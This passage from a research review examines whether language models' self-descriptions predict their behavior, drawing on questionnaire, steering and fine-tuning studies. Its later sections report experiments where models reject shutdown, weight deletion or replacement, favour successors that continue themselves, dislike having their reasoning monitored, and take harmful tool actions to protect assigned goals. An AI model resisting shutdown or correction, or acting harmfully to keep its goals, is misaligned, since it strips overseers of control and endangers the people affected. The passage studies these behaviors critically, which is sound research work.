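#### Implicit bias and the card game

Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped associations in both versions of the experiment. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a prejudice backfire, but the scoring method could also explain it. The researchers scored behavior by how well it matched the policy in question, either unbiased or quick and intuitive, and the models' associations were stereotyped under both. A model that always endorses being unbiased but always gives stereotyped answers will score low on the policy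 it endorses and high on the other, which is enough to produce a negative correlation. When the researchers instead compared changes in the reports with changes in the raw bias score, the relation was slightly positive (+0.16).

The card game was the only task in which reports and behavior varied together smoothly within each policy. The correlation within a session rose from +0.22 to +0.46 when the researchers compared how far a model's report and its play shifted between the two policies. Across sessions, however, the ordinary correlation was only +0.12, so the report accounted for between one and two percent of the variation in play. This is the most direct evidence available on the card player that calls itself careful in one session and gambles in the next, and it shows that even a question about this game would have been almost useless for predicting its play.

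#### Which models stayed coherent

Over all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell from +0.75 within a session to +0.65 in separate sessions, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from +0.38 to +0.66. Qwen3 235B, which matched human expectations best in Han and colleagues' study, fell from +0.72 to −0.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.53 even within a session, so it tended to follow policies less the more it endorsed them. The same developer made both Claude models, so one can't assume that a result for one model holds for another in its family.

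The researchers also tried to give the models a firmer identity by replacing the varied settings with 30 character descriptions, such as a makeup artist or a traditional boxer. The reports became more consistent across sessions in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but no model regained the agreement it had lost between report and behavior. The correlation fell from +0.53 to +0.38 for honesty and rose only to +0.09 for sycophancy. This agrees with the earlier persona result, and this study used much better questions.

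Even after priming is ruled out, a correlation between self-descriptions and behavior doesn't show what produces it, so steering is a better test for a common cause.

### Principles and choices

Economists have a long-standing version of this problem. A stated preference is what people say they prefer, and a revealed preference is what one can infer from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models with 23 general questions, each paired with concrete scenarios. They estimated how often a model endorsed a principle A from ten rewordings of the general question, then counted how often it chose accordingly in the scenarios:

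deviation = |P(A in the scenarios) − P(A in general)|

The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model with a deviation of 0.37 might endorse a principle 90 percent of the time and follow it 53 percent of the time.

In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should earn according to their contribution. It then considered someone who had contributed 5 percent less than others and wanted an equal bonus. The model attributed the demand to self-interest when the person was a colleague, but when the prompt said "you", it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

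Other cases are less convincing evidence of inconsistency. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, but wouldn't swerve a car into two people to save five. Someone could hold both views without contradiction. Another general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the scenarios then tell the model that it is Peter or Kate. An opinion about people in general isn't a self-description, and the model may answer as Kate rather than as itself. The average deviation therefore mixes real inconsistency with reasonable sensitivity to the details.

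Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows steeply when a model often chooses an option it had almost never endorsed. The divergence was 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini, and they take the difference to mean that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. But they calculate both measures from the same choices, so neither can show what happens inside the model.

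Gu and colleagues dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84 percent of the general questions, but it did choose sides in the concrete scenarios. A model's refusal to state a preference therefore doesn't show that it will behave neutrally. They also had to start a new session for each prompt, because models that could see an earlier answer tended to stay consistent with it.

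Other studies find similar gaps. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that the gap between the values six models stated and the actions they chose varied with the value, the culture and the topic. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested whether models changed their choice in a dilemma when the prompt named the value behind each option. Larger models and models with more alignment training generally changed their choices less. The results also depend on how models are asked, which is the subject of *Mind the Gap* (2026). Taubenfeld and colleagues had already used scenarios to show that models' self-ratings are a poor guide to the advice they give.

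### When a self-report is informative

A developer who wants to know whether a model will give way when users push back should ask it about a specific act and setting, for example whether it would change a correct answer about a medicine because a user objected. Asking whether it is agreeable in general is nearly useless for this purpose.

The developer should then test the behavior in several new sessions that contain no questionnaire. If the model gives way in some sessions and not in others for no visible reason, no self-report could predict what it will do. If it behaves consistently, its behavior is worth comparing with the self-report. By that point, the developer already has the measurement that the questionnaire was meant to replace. The questionnaire saves work only if agreement on the tested situations carries over to similar ones that are harder to test. None of these studies checked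 whether it does.

Knowing that one model's self-reports follow its own behavior doesn't help a developer choose between two models. Kocielnik and colleagues think self-reports could still be useful for this, but Contreras directly compared many more models and found almost no relation between their self-reports and their behavior, except perhaps for verbosity.

If an agent writes during a task that it will ask before deleting anything, and the sentence stays in its context, priming may make the agent more likely to ask. This can happen even if the sentence was a poor description of the model when the agent wrote it. The effect can disappear in a new session or after software trims the sentence from the context.

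## Whether one internal direction moves both self-description and behavior

A model could call itself careful and then turn over nearly every card in the game for three reasons. It might compute its questionnaire answers and its card choices from different internal representations. It might have one representation of its attitude to risk that affects its questionnaire answers and card choices through separate pathways. Or the questionnaire and the game might put it in such different states that its answers and choices are not comparable.

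All three would produce the same mismatch, so comparing more answers with more choices can't distinguish them. Steering can at least partly distinguish them, because researchers can add the same vector at the same strength while the model answers the questionnaire and while it plays in a separate session. If both outputs depend on one representation of risk, steering along it should change both. If the mismatch arose only because the two tests set the model up differently, adding the same vector in both should shrink the mismatch.

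The control is imperfect because the model still reads a different prompt in each test. The same vector v is therefore added to different activations, giving h(questionnaire) + αv in one test and h(game) + αv in the other.

### Nine ways to build a risk direction

Kocielnik and colleagues made this comparison in their October 2026 steering study, using chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. Besides the card game, the models played the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a balloon adds money but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and loses it all. The model had to state its number of cards or pumps in advance. Instead of sampling an answer, the researchers read off the probability of every possible number. For the card game they computed

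risk taken = log [P(more than 16 cards) / P(16 cards or fewer)]

The self-reports came from two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory has no questions about risk, so the researchers scored how closely the answers matched the profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be high on extraversion and openness and low on neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. On the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on horse races.

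The nine methods fall into four families, most of them using the usual subtraction:

- Task instructions (two methods) contrast being told to take risks in a particular game with being told to avoid them.
- Own choices (two methods) use no description of risk at all. The researchers ranked game boards by how many cards or pumps the model was expected to choose, then contrasted its activations on the high and low boards.
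- Risk traits (three methods) contrast descriptions of a thrill-seeker or gambler with descriptions of a cautious person. One of the three follows the persona vector recipe.
- Big Five profiles (two methods) describe the personality typical of risk-takers, without mentioning risk.

The researchers measured each direction's effect as the score under a positive push minus the score under an equal negative push. They did the same with eight random directions per model. An effect passed only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test passed, and gives median effects in units of that standard deviation.

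| Direction built from | Behavior: passed | Behavior: median | Self-report: passed | Self-report: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk scale) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | no consistent effect | 1.8 |
| Risk traits and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |

When the models were pushed towards "thrill-seeker", they described themselves as bigger risk-takers but did not play more riskily. A push derived from their own choices greatly changed how they played but barely changed their self-descriptions.

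One might suspect that the trait directions were just too weak. Kocielnik and colleagues raised the strength of most methods to eight times the standard level, and the average effect of the trait directions on behavior never exceeded 1.3 standard deviations. They also gave the models the same descriptions as system prompts, which typically moved the models 11 times as much as steering at standard strength. To compare the balance, they computed

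behavioral share = b / (|b| + |s|)

where b is the effect on behavior and s the effect on self-report, so 0.5 means that the two effects are equal. As prompts, the task instructions had a median share of 0.51 and the trait descriptions 0.15. Even at full strength, then, the trait descriptions mostly changed what the models said.

The balloon results deserve less weight than the card results. The models put about 98 percent of their probability on answers the researchers could score in the card game, but only about 4 percent in the balloon task, where they rarely began their responses with a bare number.

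### What the directions might be about

The own-choice directions come from a contrast between boards, so they may not reflect the model's appetite for risk. A model turns over more cards when it judges that the board favors doing so. Each direction may therefore encode something like "this is a good board", and steering the model along it may make every board look better, which wouldn't require the model to represent itself.

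The results fit this reading, because a general willingness to take risks should have carried over between the games better than the own-choice directions did. On average, these directions kept only 7 percent of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other game. For one direction built from the balloon task, changing the push from negative to positive multiplied the odds of a high number of pumps by about five, but the odds of turning over more than half the cards by only about 1.03.

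A different problem with the task instructions is that "Flip as many cards as possible" calls for a large number as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions to capture such surface cues, including one that contrasted instructions to turn over many cards with instructions to turn over few. Although these instructions did not mention risk, the resulting direction moved card play more than the one built from a command to take maximum risks (2.9 compared with 1.9 on the log scale).

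Removing the components along all twelve cue directions left the task instructions with 32 percent of their effect on behavior (95 percent interval, 18 to 47). The remaining effect was no longer distinguishable from the effects of random directions, even at higher strengths. The own-choice directions kept 74 percent of their effect on behavior. The task instructions kept about two thirds of their effect on self-reports, so the loss was mainly in behavior.

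This removal may be too thorough. Taking more risk in the card game means turning over more cards, so a direction for "many cards" contains part of what the researchers wanted to keep, as they partly acknowledge. Still, if a general attitude to risk had produced the effect, more of the effect should have remained.

The self-report scores are also subject to surface effects. A bare instruction to choose large quantities moved the Big Five score about as much as some of the trait directions did. Shared wording may also strengthen the trait directions' effect on the score, since many of their descriptions began "Act as if you're someone who" and the inventory's statements begin "I see myself as someone who".

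According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a steering vector that reliably changes behavior lets researchers control that behavior, but to claim that the model represents the corresponding concept, they also need evidence that the vector corresponds to a stable, reusable variable in the model's own computation. An own-choice direction that barely works in a second gambling game provides little evidence that the variable is reusable.

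A direction can also correlate with behavior without giving reliable control over it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied a direction in Gemma that distinguishes settled gains and losses from those still on paper, a difference that can influence how much people bet. Wagers were larger when activations lay further along this direction, but steering along it did not change the median wager. At one strength, steering in the opposite direction slightly raised the average wager.

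### Separate directions and shared processing

Researchers measure how similar two directions a and b are by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

A cosine of 1 means two directions point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular, or orthogonal. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.01, so we should expect unrelated directions to be nearly orthogonal.

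Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, with a behavior direction (1, 0) and a self-report direction (0, 1). Suppose its later layers compute

card score = g × first number

self-rating = g × second number

where g is a processing step that both outputs pass through, for instance one that turns internal states into numerical answers. With activations (3, 5) and g = 1, the card score is 3 and the self-rating is 5. Adding twice the behavior direction gives (5, 5), which raises the card score to 5 and leaves the self-rating alone. The two directions are perfectly orthogonal. But if a researcher disables the shared step by setting g to 0, neither push has any effect. Orthogonality at the point where the researcher adds the vector shows nothing about g.

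Kocielnik and colleagues found something similar in the real models. The directions that moved behavior were nearly orthogonal to those that moved self-reports, while directions that moved the same output were much more alike. The researchers also tested steering vectors after removing the components they shared with other directions. Own-choice vectors kept 92 percent of their effect on behavior without the components they shared with the self-report directions. Task-instruction vectors kept all of their effect on self-reports without the components they shared with the own-choice directions.

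When they instead left the steering vector intact and removed the own-choice directions from the model's activations at every layer, the task instructions kept only 29 percent of their effect on self-reports. Some later step in producing the self-report apparently depends on the same part of the activation space as card and balloon choices, although the vectors hardly overlap.

Removing the twelve cue directions from the activations almost eliminated the effect of steering on self-reports, while removing twelve random directions left 99 percent of it. But removing the cue directions also changed the models' unsteered answers. The researchers therefore suspect that they may have damaged the models' ability to produce ratings, much like setting g to 0, rather than a shared representation of risk.

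Geometry is an unreliable guide in other ways. Removing 5 percent of the length of a task-instruction direction reduced its effect on behavior by 59 percent, so a small overlap can matter a great deal. Kocielnik and colleagues also cite an earlier search that found more than 800 orthogonal directions that all made a model write code, which shows that very different directions can produce the same result. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested more systematically whether geometry predicts the effects of steering, using seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, in four models. The similarity between two directions only modestly predicted whether steering one behavior would change the other.

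### Agreement and opposition

Kocielnik and colleagues moved models' self-reports and behavior in opposite directions by combining a direction that moves behavior with one that moves self-reports. A single direction controlling both could only raise or lower them together. When the two combined directions pointed the same way, the risk a model reported and the risk it took moved together in 91 percent of cases. When they pointed opposite ways, reported risk and actual risk moved in opposite directions in 77 percent of cases, ranging from 69 to 89 percent depending on the model. Making a model report more risk than it took was about as easy as making it report less.

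However, the two outputs are not completely independent. Moving them in opposite directions was harder when the behavior direction alone also moved self-reports the same way as behavior. In Qwen, opposite movement was as easy to produce as matching movement, but in Ministral its success rate was 29 percentage points lower. This suggests a weak link between what these models say about risk and what they do, and that link varies by model.

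These findings count most clearly against the simplest version of a shared representation, in which one general attitude to risk in the middle layers drives both outputs. None of the nine methods found such a direction. It could still exist, since many other methods are possible, or the two outputs could draw on a shared representation in later layers. The findings also weaken the idea that the questionnaire and game merely set the model up differently, because the mismatch persisted when the same direction was injected in both. Separate representations at the point of injection, followed by some shared processing, fit the data best.

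Training may create a link between self-description and behavior that did not appear in the steering experiments. As described earlier, fine-tuning on risky choices produced a single vector that was enough to make models describe themselves as risk-seeking. That training also changed the models' choices, whereas the own-choice directions came from contrasts between boards that the unmodified model already treated differently. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen a connection that is weak in the original model. The training examples also described options in words, which may activate the concept of risk more directly than a number of cards does.

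### Where trait directions did change behavior

In other studies, pushing models along a trait direction did change what they chose. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5 7B from altruistic and selfish answers to 50 moral dilemmas. They then had the model play the Dictator Game, in which it receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average when unsteered and up to $55 when pushed strongly towards altruism. Its reasons also changed, with the word "utility" appearing about 1.5 times per response when it was pushed towards selfishness and almost never when it was pushed towards altruism.

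The control worked mainly for pushes toward altruism. Pushes away from it had weak effects, and the strongest of these even raised offers in two of the games. Sun and Zhang take this as a sign that selfishness isn't simply the opposite end of the altruism direction.

As they increased the strength of their forgiveness vector, another language model rated the responses as more forgiving, but the choices in several games became less forgiving. In a game about trusting a partner who had previously betrayed it, the steered model wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence and sent small sums of around $30. Without steering, it tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and discuss what it could gain by investing.

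Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, chose their directions more carefully. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high and one low on the trait, and looked for features that were active mainly for one side. They then steered an 8-billion-parameter model with each candidate feature and kept those that changed its answers coherently.

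On a separate set of everyday situations, the model chose the extraverted option in 45 percent of its valid responses without steering, 66 percent with positive steering and 40 percent with negative steering. For neuroticism, the figures were 21, 44 and 10 percent. For openness, they barely changed, at 52, 54 and 52 percent. The same steering changed scores on tests of social ability in ways that resemble findings in people. For example, steering the extraversion feature improved expressive skill and worsened attention to detail.

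Zhang and colleagues measured behavior as advice to a user and accuracy on a test, and advice is an imperfect guide to what a model does itself. They also didn't compare the effects with self-reports under the same intervention, so their results can't show that one feature moves both self-reports and behavior.

#### Model, construction or task?

A difference between models is unlikely to be the main explanation. Sun and Zhang changed behavior in Qwen2.5 7B, and a chat version of the same model was one of the four in which trait directions had no effect on gambling.

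The way researchers build a direction clearly matters. Zhang and colleagues found one feature that was active in 88 percent of conscientious reactions and 10 percent of careless ones, but steering with it left the model's answers practically unchanged. If they had chosen features only by what activated them, they could have picked that one. *Parasite Features* (2026) explains more generally that the direction a model uses to tell inputs apart and the direction that changes its output can be different and causally independent. Ordinary subtraction also did badly in some of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. For extraversion, steering either way along the subtracted direction made the model choose fewer extraverted options.

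Selection by effect can't explain the altruism result, though, because Sun and Zhang used ordinary subtraction. One of Kocielnik and colleagues' methods for risk traits worked in much the same way, averaging activations over the model's own in-character responses, and it also failed to change gambling behavior. But they tested it only at standard strength, so stronger steering might have worked.

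The task is a more promising explanation. Giving away money is close to what "altruistic" means, and the dilemmas used to build the altruism vector included charitable giving. Turning over 20 cards is less closely related to being a thrill-seeker. Risk-taking may be a difficult case even in people, whose scores on different gambling tasks correlate weakly with one another and with their self-descriptions.

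Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing this within gambling. They had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, each time keeping the winner and replacing the loser with a random new gamble. They inferred the model's preferences from the kinds of gamble it kept most often, then used regression to find a direction in its activations that predicted those preferences. Steering the model along this direction made it more willing to take risky bets, while a direction built from words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. This agrees with the October 2026 results, where the model's own choices were also a much better source for the direction.

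Beyond gambling, Zhu and colleagues' method also changed how risky the model rated activities such as bungee jumping, and how it completed sentences about them. These ratings describe the activities, not the model's willingness to do them, so the result need not conflict with the 7 percent transfer between the card and balloon games. Zhu and colleagues also found that steering worked best at different layers for choices and ratings, and they computed a separate vector for each layer. The results therefore show that one method can change both choices and ratings, but not that a single direction does.

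Whether the model reasons in writing may also matter. Sun and Zhang's model wrote a justification along with its decision, and Zhang and colleagues' model had to reason before choosing, so steering could have changed the written reasons, which then changed the choice. Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities of the numbers directly, so their model could not reason in writing. A trait direction might affect gambling by leading the model to write an argument for being bold, even if it has no effect on an immediate choice. None of these experiments compared choices made with and without written reasoning.

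Two further studies suggest that results can depend on the format of the test. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that Big Five directions reliably changed ratings and forced choices, but their effects otherwise depended heavily on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode those effects. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned for a certain personality did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but less well on open-ended answers about situations and on a measure of writing style.

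Even a direction that changed both self-description and behavior might represent a trait in general, without representing the model as having it. Sun and Zhang offer a partial test by comparing a vector for the model's own altruism with one built from its expectations about other players' altruism. The expectation vector changed predictions about others more than the own-altruism vector did, and more consistently in the intended direction. The model therefore represents its own altruism and that of others at least partly separately, although the difference between deciding and predicting could alone separate the vectors. None of the nine risk directions came from a contrast that kept the choice the same and changed only who was making it.

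## Whether teaching a model what it is changes what it does

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only reveal connections the model already has, whereas training can create new ones. Researchers could test whether training changes only a model's self-description by training it solely on statements about what it is, such as "I am my weights", and then offering it a choice that those statements never mention. If its choices shift in line with the statements, the training has changed more than the self-description.

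### Five identities and five losses

Hao and Ho ran this experiment in October 2026 with their five candidates for "I" (weights, running instance, model family, goal and preferences). For each candidate, they wrote 100 questions about what "I" refers to, what counts as the same self, which changes it survives and what ends it. Paraphrasing expanded these to 1,200 short dialogues per candidate. One language model wrote the answers, and another checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, an intention, an action, a value judgment or a claim to be conscious. Hao and Ho then fine-tuned five open models on each set, producing 25 trained versions.

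In the main test, a message describes a change to the model's deployment that would permanently end one of the five things, and asks the model whether to accept it. For example, an update would install new parameters and delete every copy of the old ones. Accepting and rejecting the change both meet the team's requirements, so the model has no task-related reason to refuse. Each version answered each scenario 64 times. The table gives the percentage of decisions that rejected the change, averaged over the five models.

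| Proposed change | Untrained | Trained to identify with what would end | Trained on the other four identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all copies of the parameters | 53 | 71 | 24 |
| End the running process | 29 | 62 | 7 |
| Retire the model family | 39 | 82 | 58 |
| Replace the objective | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Replace the preferences | 97 | 91 | 67 |

The table averages the rates that Hao and Ho list for each model. Compared with the untrained models, rejection rose by 18 percentage points for the parameters, 32 for the process and 43 for the family. It stayed level for the objective and fell by 6 points for the preferences. These rates don't support Hao and Ho's description of the result as a rise of 8 to 52 points over the untrained models, with every identity moving in the expected direction. Their published figures are close to the differences between the table's last two columns, which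 compare models trained on the matching identity with models trained on a different one.

All the trained versions had the same amount of training in the same format, so the second comparison shows that the content of the identity matters. In every row, the models that had learned to identify with the thing at stake defended it more than the others. But this comparison can't show that they defended it more than they would have without any training. For the preferences, the untrained rate was already so high that it had almost no room to rise. For the objective, the untrained average includes gpt-oss-120b, which usually declined to answer and reached a decision in only 9 of 64 responses. Without that model, rejection rose from 64 to 79 percent.

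Identity training usually lowered the models' resistance to changes that didn't threaten the identity they had learned. Rejection fell below the untrained rate in 14 of the 20 such combinations of identity and change. Models that identified with their family rejected the deletion of their parameters only 5 percent of the time. The main exception was the process identity, which also raised resistance to three of the four other changes. Individual models could also depart from the average. Gemma rejected the end of its process in every response before training, but only 22 percent of the time after learning that it was that process.

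In a second scenario, the models picked three of six things to carry over to a new deployment. Models trained on the weights identity ranked their exact parameter values first in 90 percent of responses, up from 5 percent before training. Models trained on the family identity almost never ranked the archive of earlier checkpoints first. When Hao and Ho reworded that option to mention the whole model series, including planned successors, these models ranked it first 63 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the untrained models. This difference is reasonable, since an archive of earlier checkpoints is not the same as a model family, but it also shows how much the results depend on how closely an option matches the definition the model has learned.

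### Deleted weights and surviving copies

The weights identity gives the clearest evidence that the models applied what they had learned. Its definition includes the sentence "You end when that tensor no longer exists anywhere", where the tensor is the array of trained parameters. Three scenarios apply this definition to different facts:

- An update deletes every copy of the parameters. The tensor no longer exists, so the model ends. The trained models approved this 29 percent of the time.
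- A shutdown ends the process and deletes its parameters, but an identical deployment takes over. The tensor still exists elsewhere, so the model continues. The trained models approved this 74 percent of the time.
- The same shutdown takes place, but an unrelated model takes over. The trained models approved this 18 percent of the time.

On average, the untrained models approved a shutdown 47 percent of the time when a model with identical weights would replace them and 58 percent when an unrelated model would, a slight preference for the unrelated replacement. After training to identify with their weights, all five models preferred the identical replacement, by 39 to 75 percentage points. Models trained to identify with their process approved the same two shutdowns only 11 and 5 percent of the time, as that definition of identity implies. A stronger habit of refusing shutdown couldn't produce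 this pattern, because the weights identity made the models more willing, on average, to accept a shutdown that left a copy running.

The models' self-descriptions changed in the same way as their choices. When Hao and Ho asked whether an identical deployment elsewhere was the model itself, the weights versions said yes in 70 percent of responses, the process versions never did, and the untrained models said yes less than 1 percent of the time. Neither the shutdown nor the copy had appeared in training.

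The definition alone doesn't imply that a model should refuse anything. To get from "this would end me" to "I decline", a model also needs the premise that its own end is something to avoid. Hao and Ho kept explicit preferences out of the training data, but the phrase "you end" isn't neutral. Pretraining text is full of people and characters who try not to die, and the models could have learned the missing premise from it. We would expect this on Marks and colleagues' account of models as predictors of characters.

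### Copies and successors

Hao and Ho conclude that these identities make models want to reproduce, but their results are mixed. Untrained models approved a pointless copy of their own deployment 15 percent of the time. After training on an identity that can exist in several places at once, average approval was between 42 and 53 percent, depending on the identity. But approval of copying an unrelated deployment also rose, from zero to between 16 and 29 percent. Hao and Ho counted refusals to answer as disapproval, and untrained gpt-oss-120b refused in 28 of 32 responses, so part of the rise came from that model starting to answer. In Gemma, approval of copying its own deployment fell from 69 percent to 12 percent or less.

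The models also had to configure a more capable successor. Untrained models nearly always chose one that would take instructions from the operator, and chose a continuation of themselves 4 percent of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose a continuation 43 to 48 percent of the time. Hao and Ho describe this as acting against the operator's instruction, but the scenario contains no such instruction and leaves the choice to the model.

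They also conclude that the models wanted to continue themselves, not just to spread a belief about identity. Given the choice, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences passed that same trait on to the successor at least 94 percent of the time. However, three of the five models also configured a successor for an unrelated deployment, and their trained versions made nearly the same choices for it as for their own. A general preference for successors that resemble their predecessors would explain both results without any concern for the self.

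### Training a model to claim consciousness

A model's identity is what it uses "I" to refer to. Other researchers have changed how a model describes that self. In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text in which the models claim to be conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) lists the preferences that appeared afterwards: the models disliked having their reasoning monitored, expressed sadness about shutdown, wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these preferences appeared explicitly in the training text.

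On practical tasks, the same models remained "cooperative and helpful". The new preferences were strongest in GPT-4.1 and weaker in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. If a model expresses a preference for autonomy but still does as users ask, the training may have changed mainly how it describes itself, or it may have produced a preference that the model doesn't act on. To tell these apart, researchers would need tasks in which cooperating conflicts with a preference the model now expresses, such as a task that requires it to erase its own memory.

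Ishikawa and colleagues trained five small models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, to express feelings, a will of their own and a wish to continue existing. Any further training can damage a model's abilities, so they compared each model with a copy rewarded for the opposite answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered yes when asked whether it felt anxious that its existence would end, while its copy answered that it had no consciousness or emotions.

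These stark differences in self-description came with only small differences on other tests. On a test of resistance to common misconceptions, all five expressive models scored lower than their twins, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. When a user offered an opinion along with a question, the expressive models gave the right answer 0.2 to 1.6 points more often. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the expressive Llama model changed its answer 2.9 points more often than its twin, while the three Qwen models showed no clear difference. Most of these benchmarks measure ability, and they show that a model can describe itself very differently and still do ordinary work much as before. None put the model's continued existence at stake, so they don't show what it would do about a shutdown.

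### Identity in a prompt

System prompts can also give a model an identity. In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) used them to tell models where the self begins and ends, for example at the running instance, the weights or the persona. Hao and Ho report that the study measured how these prompts affected results on a test of misaligned behavior and which identities models said they preferred. Douglas and colleagues argue that moving the boundary of the self can change behavior as much as changing a model's goals can. They also showed that a persona created by fine-tuning could direct its own replication into fresh weights, which goes further than approving a copy in a questionnaire.

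Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that one line stating a model's identity is enough to change some of its judgments. They gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two model names beside each. Through the API, without the usual system prompt, GPT-4o showed no preference between GPT and Gemini, with 53 percent of its answers favoring GPT. That figure was 94 percent when the line "You are ChatGPT" was added, and 0.2 percent when the prompt identified the model as Gemini. The effect also appeared with Kingo, a model the researchers made up.

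They then asked for ratings of job applicants, security software and a medical chatbot, each connected in some way to one of the models. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave a higher rating to whatever was connected with the identity in the prompt. The differences were small, often under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o's prompt called it ChatGPT, it rated software built on GPT at 5.74 and the same software built on Gemini at 5.62. When the prompt called it Gemini, the ratings were 5.60 and 5.88.

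Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect. But a model could still be playing a character who believes itself to be fair. Either way, the identity named in the prompt changed the models' ratings, which are not self-descriptions. So a prompt can affect more than what a model says about itself, at least when the model is judging something connected to that identity.

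### Between saying and doing

Most of the evidence so far consists of choices that models make in situations described to them. A model that answers "I decline the update" gives a short text answer to a question about itself without stopping any update, so its choice resembles a self-report. Unlike a questionnaire item, though, the question asks for a decision about particular facts, which a model can make without describing its own character. Such choices fall between self-description and behavior, and how close they are to behavior depends on whether the same model would choose the same way when its choice had effects.

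Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give four reasons to doubt that a model's questionnaire answers show how it would behave as an agent. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and work over many steps. First, its input is different. A questionnaire might state that the model's weights will be retired tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself, while an agent might find the same fact in one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Second, its possible outputs are different, because it isn't given two options to pick from. Third, it gets feedback after each step and can adapt. Fourth, the surrounding software prompts it to plan and gives it a memory, which changes how it processes the situation.

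They accept that it is still an open empirical question whether a model's answers carry over to its behavior as an agent. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested this directly in one model, Qwen2.5 32B, by presenting the same conflicts in several formats. In each conflict, the model could protect a goal only by doing something harmful. The table shows how often it chose the harmful action across 94 conflicts.

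| Format | Harmful choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Picks one of two labels | 38 |
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 48 |
| Issues a single tool call | 74 |
| Works in a mailbox, with the conflict spelled out | 45 |
| Same mailbox, but must work out which action protects the goal | 25 |
| Same mailbox, but must also find the relevant messages | 3 |

A developer who relied on the two-option question would have underestimated the harmful tool calls by half and greatly overestimated the harm in the last mailbox. But the last figure doesn't mean that the model refused. Jaipersaud and Creager split each rate into two parts:

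harmful rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

For the single tool call, this is 0.869 × 0.849 = 0.738. In the last mailbox, only about 16 percent of runs reached a decision, and roughly 18 percent of those decisions were harmful, so about 3 percent of all runs ended in a harmful decision. That low rate is not a sign of safety, because current agents are far more capable than Qwen2.5 32B and would probably leave fewer runs unresolved.

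In another experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted an answer to the two-option question into the transcript and then told the model to act. The model made the harmful tool call 98 percent of the time after an inserted harmful answer and 3 percent of the time after an inserted refusal. Its action nearly always matched the answer, even though the researchers had supplied it, much as a questionnaire still in the context changed how models responded to users' opinions. If one of Hao and Ho's models declined an update and then immediately had to call a tool, it would very likely call the one that blocks the update, but we can infer little from this about what it would do if nobody had asked first.

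Two-option scenarios have another weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI (2026)* points out that well-known tests of resistance to shutdown made a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal. A model might choose that act to solve the problem it was set, without valuing its own survival. Hao and Ho's scenarios largely avoid this objection because both options meet the task's requirements. But the model still reads exactly what is at stake and only has to approve or decline, so it never has to notice a threat to itself or think of a response.

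*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models (2026)* describes a less restricted test of models trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, another model talked with them for up to eight turns, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive, which shows that a model can get a high score through argument alone. The training gave the models reasons to continue, which Hao and Ho deliberately left out, so the results can't show that an identity alone would have the same effect.

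### What else the training may have changed

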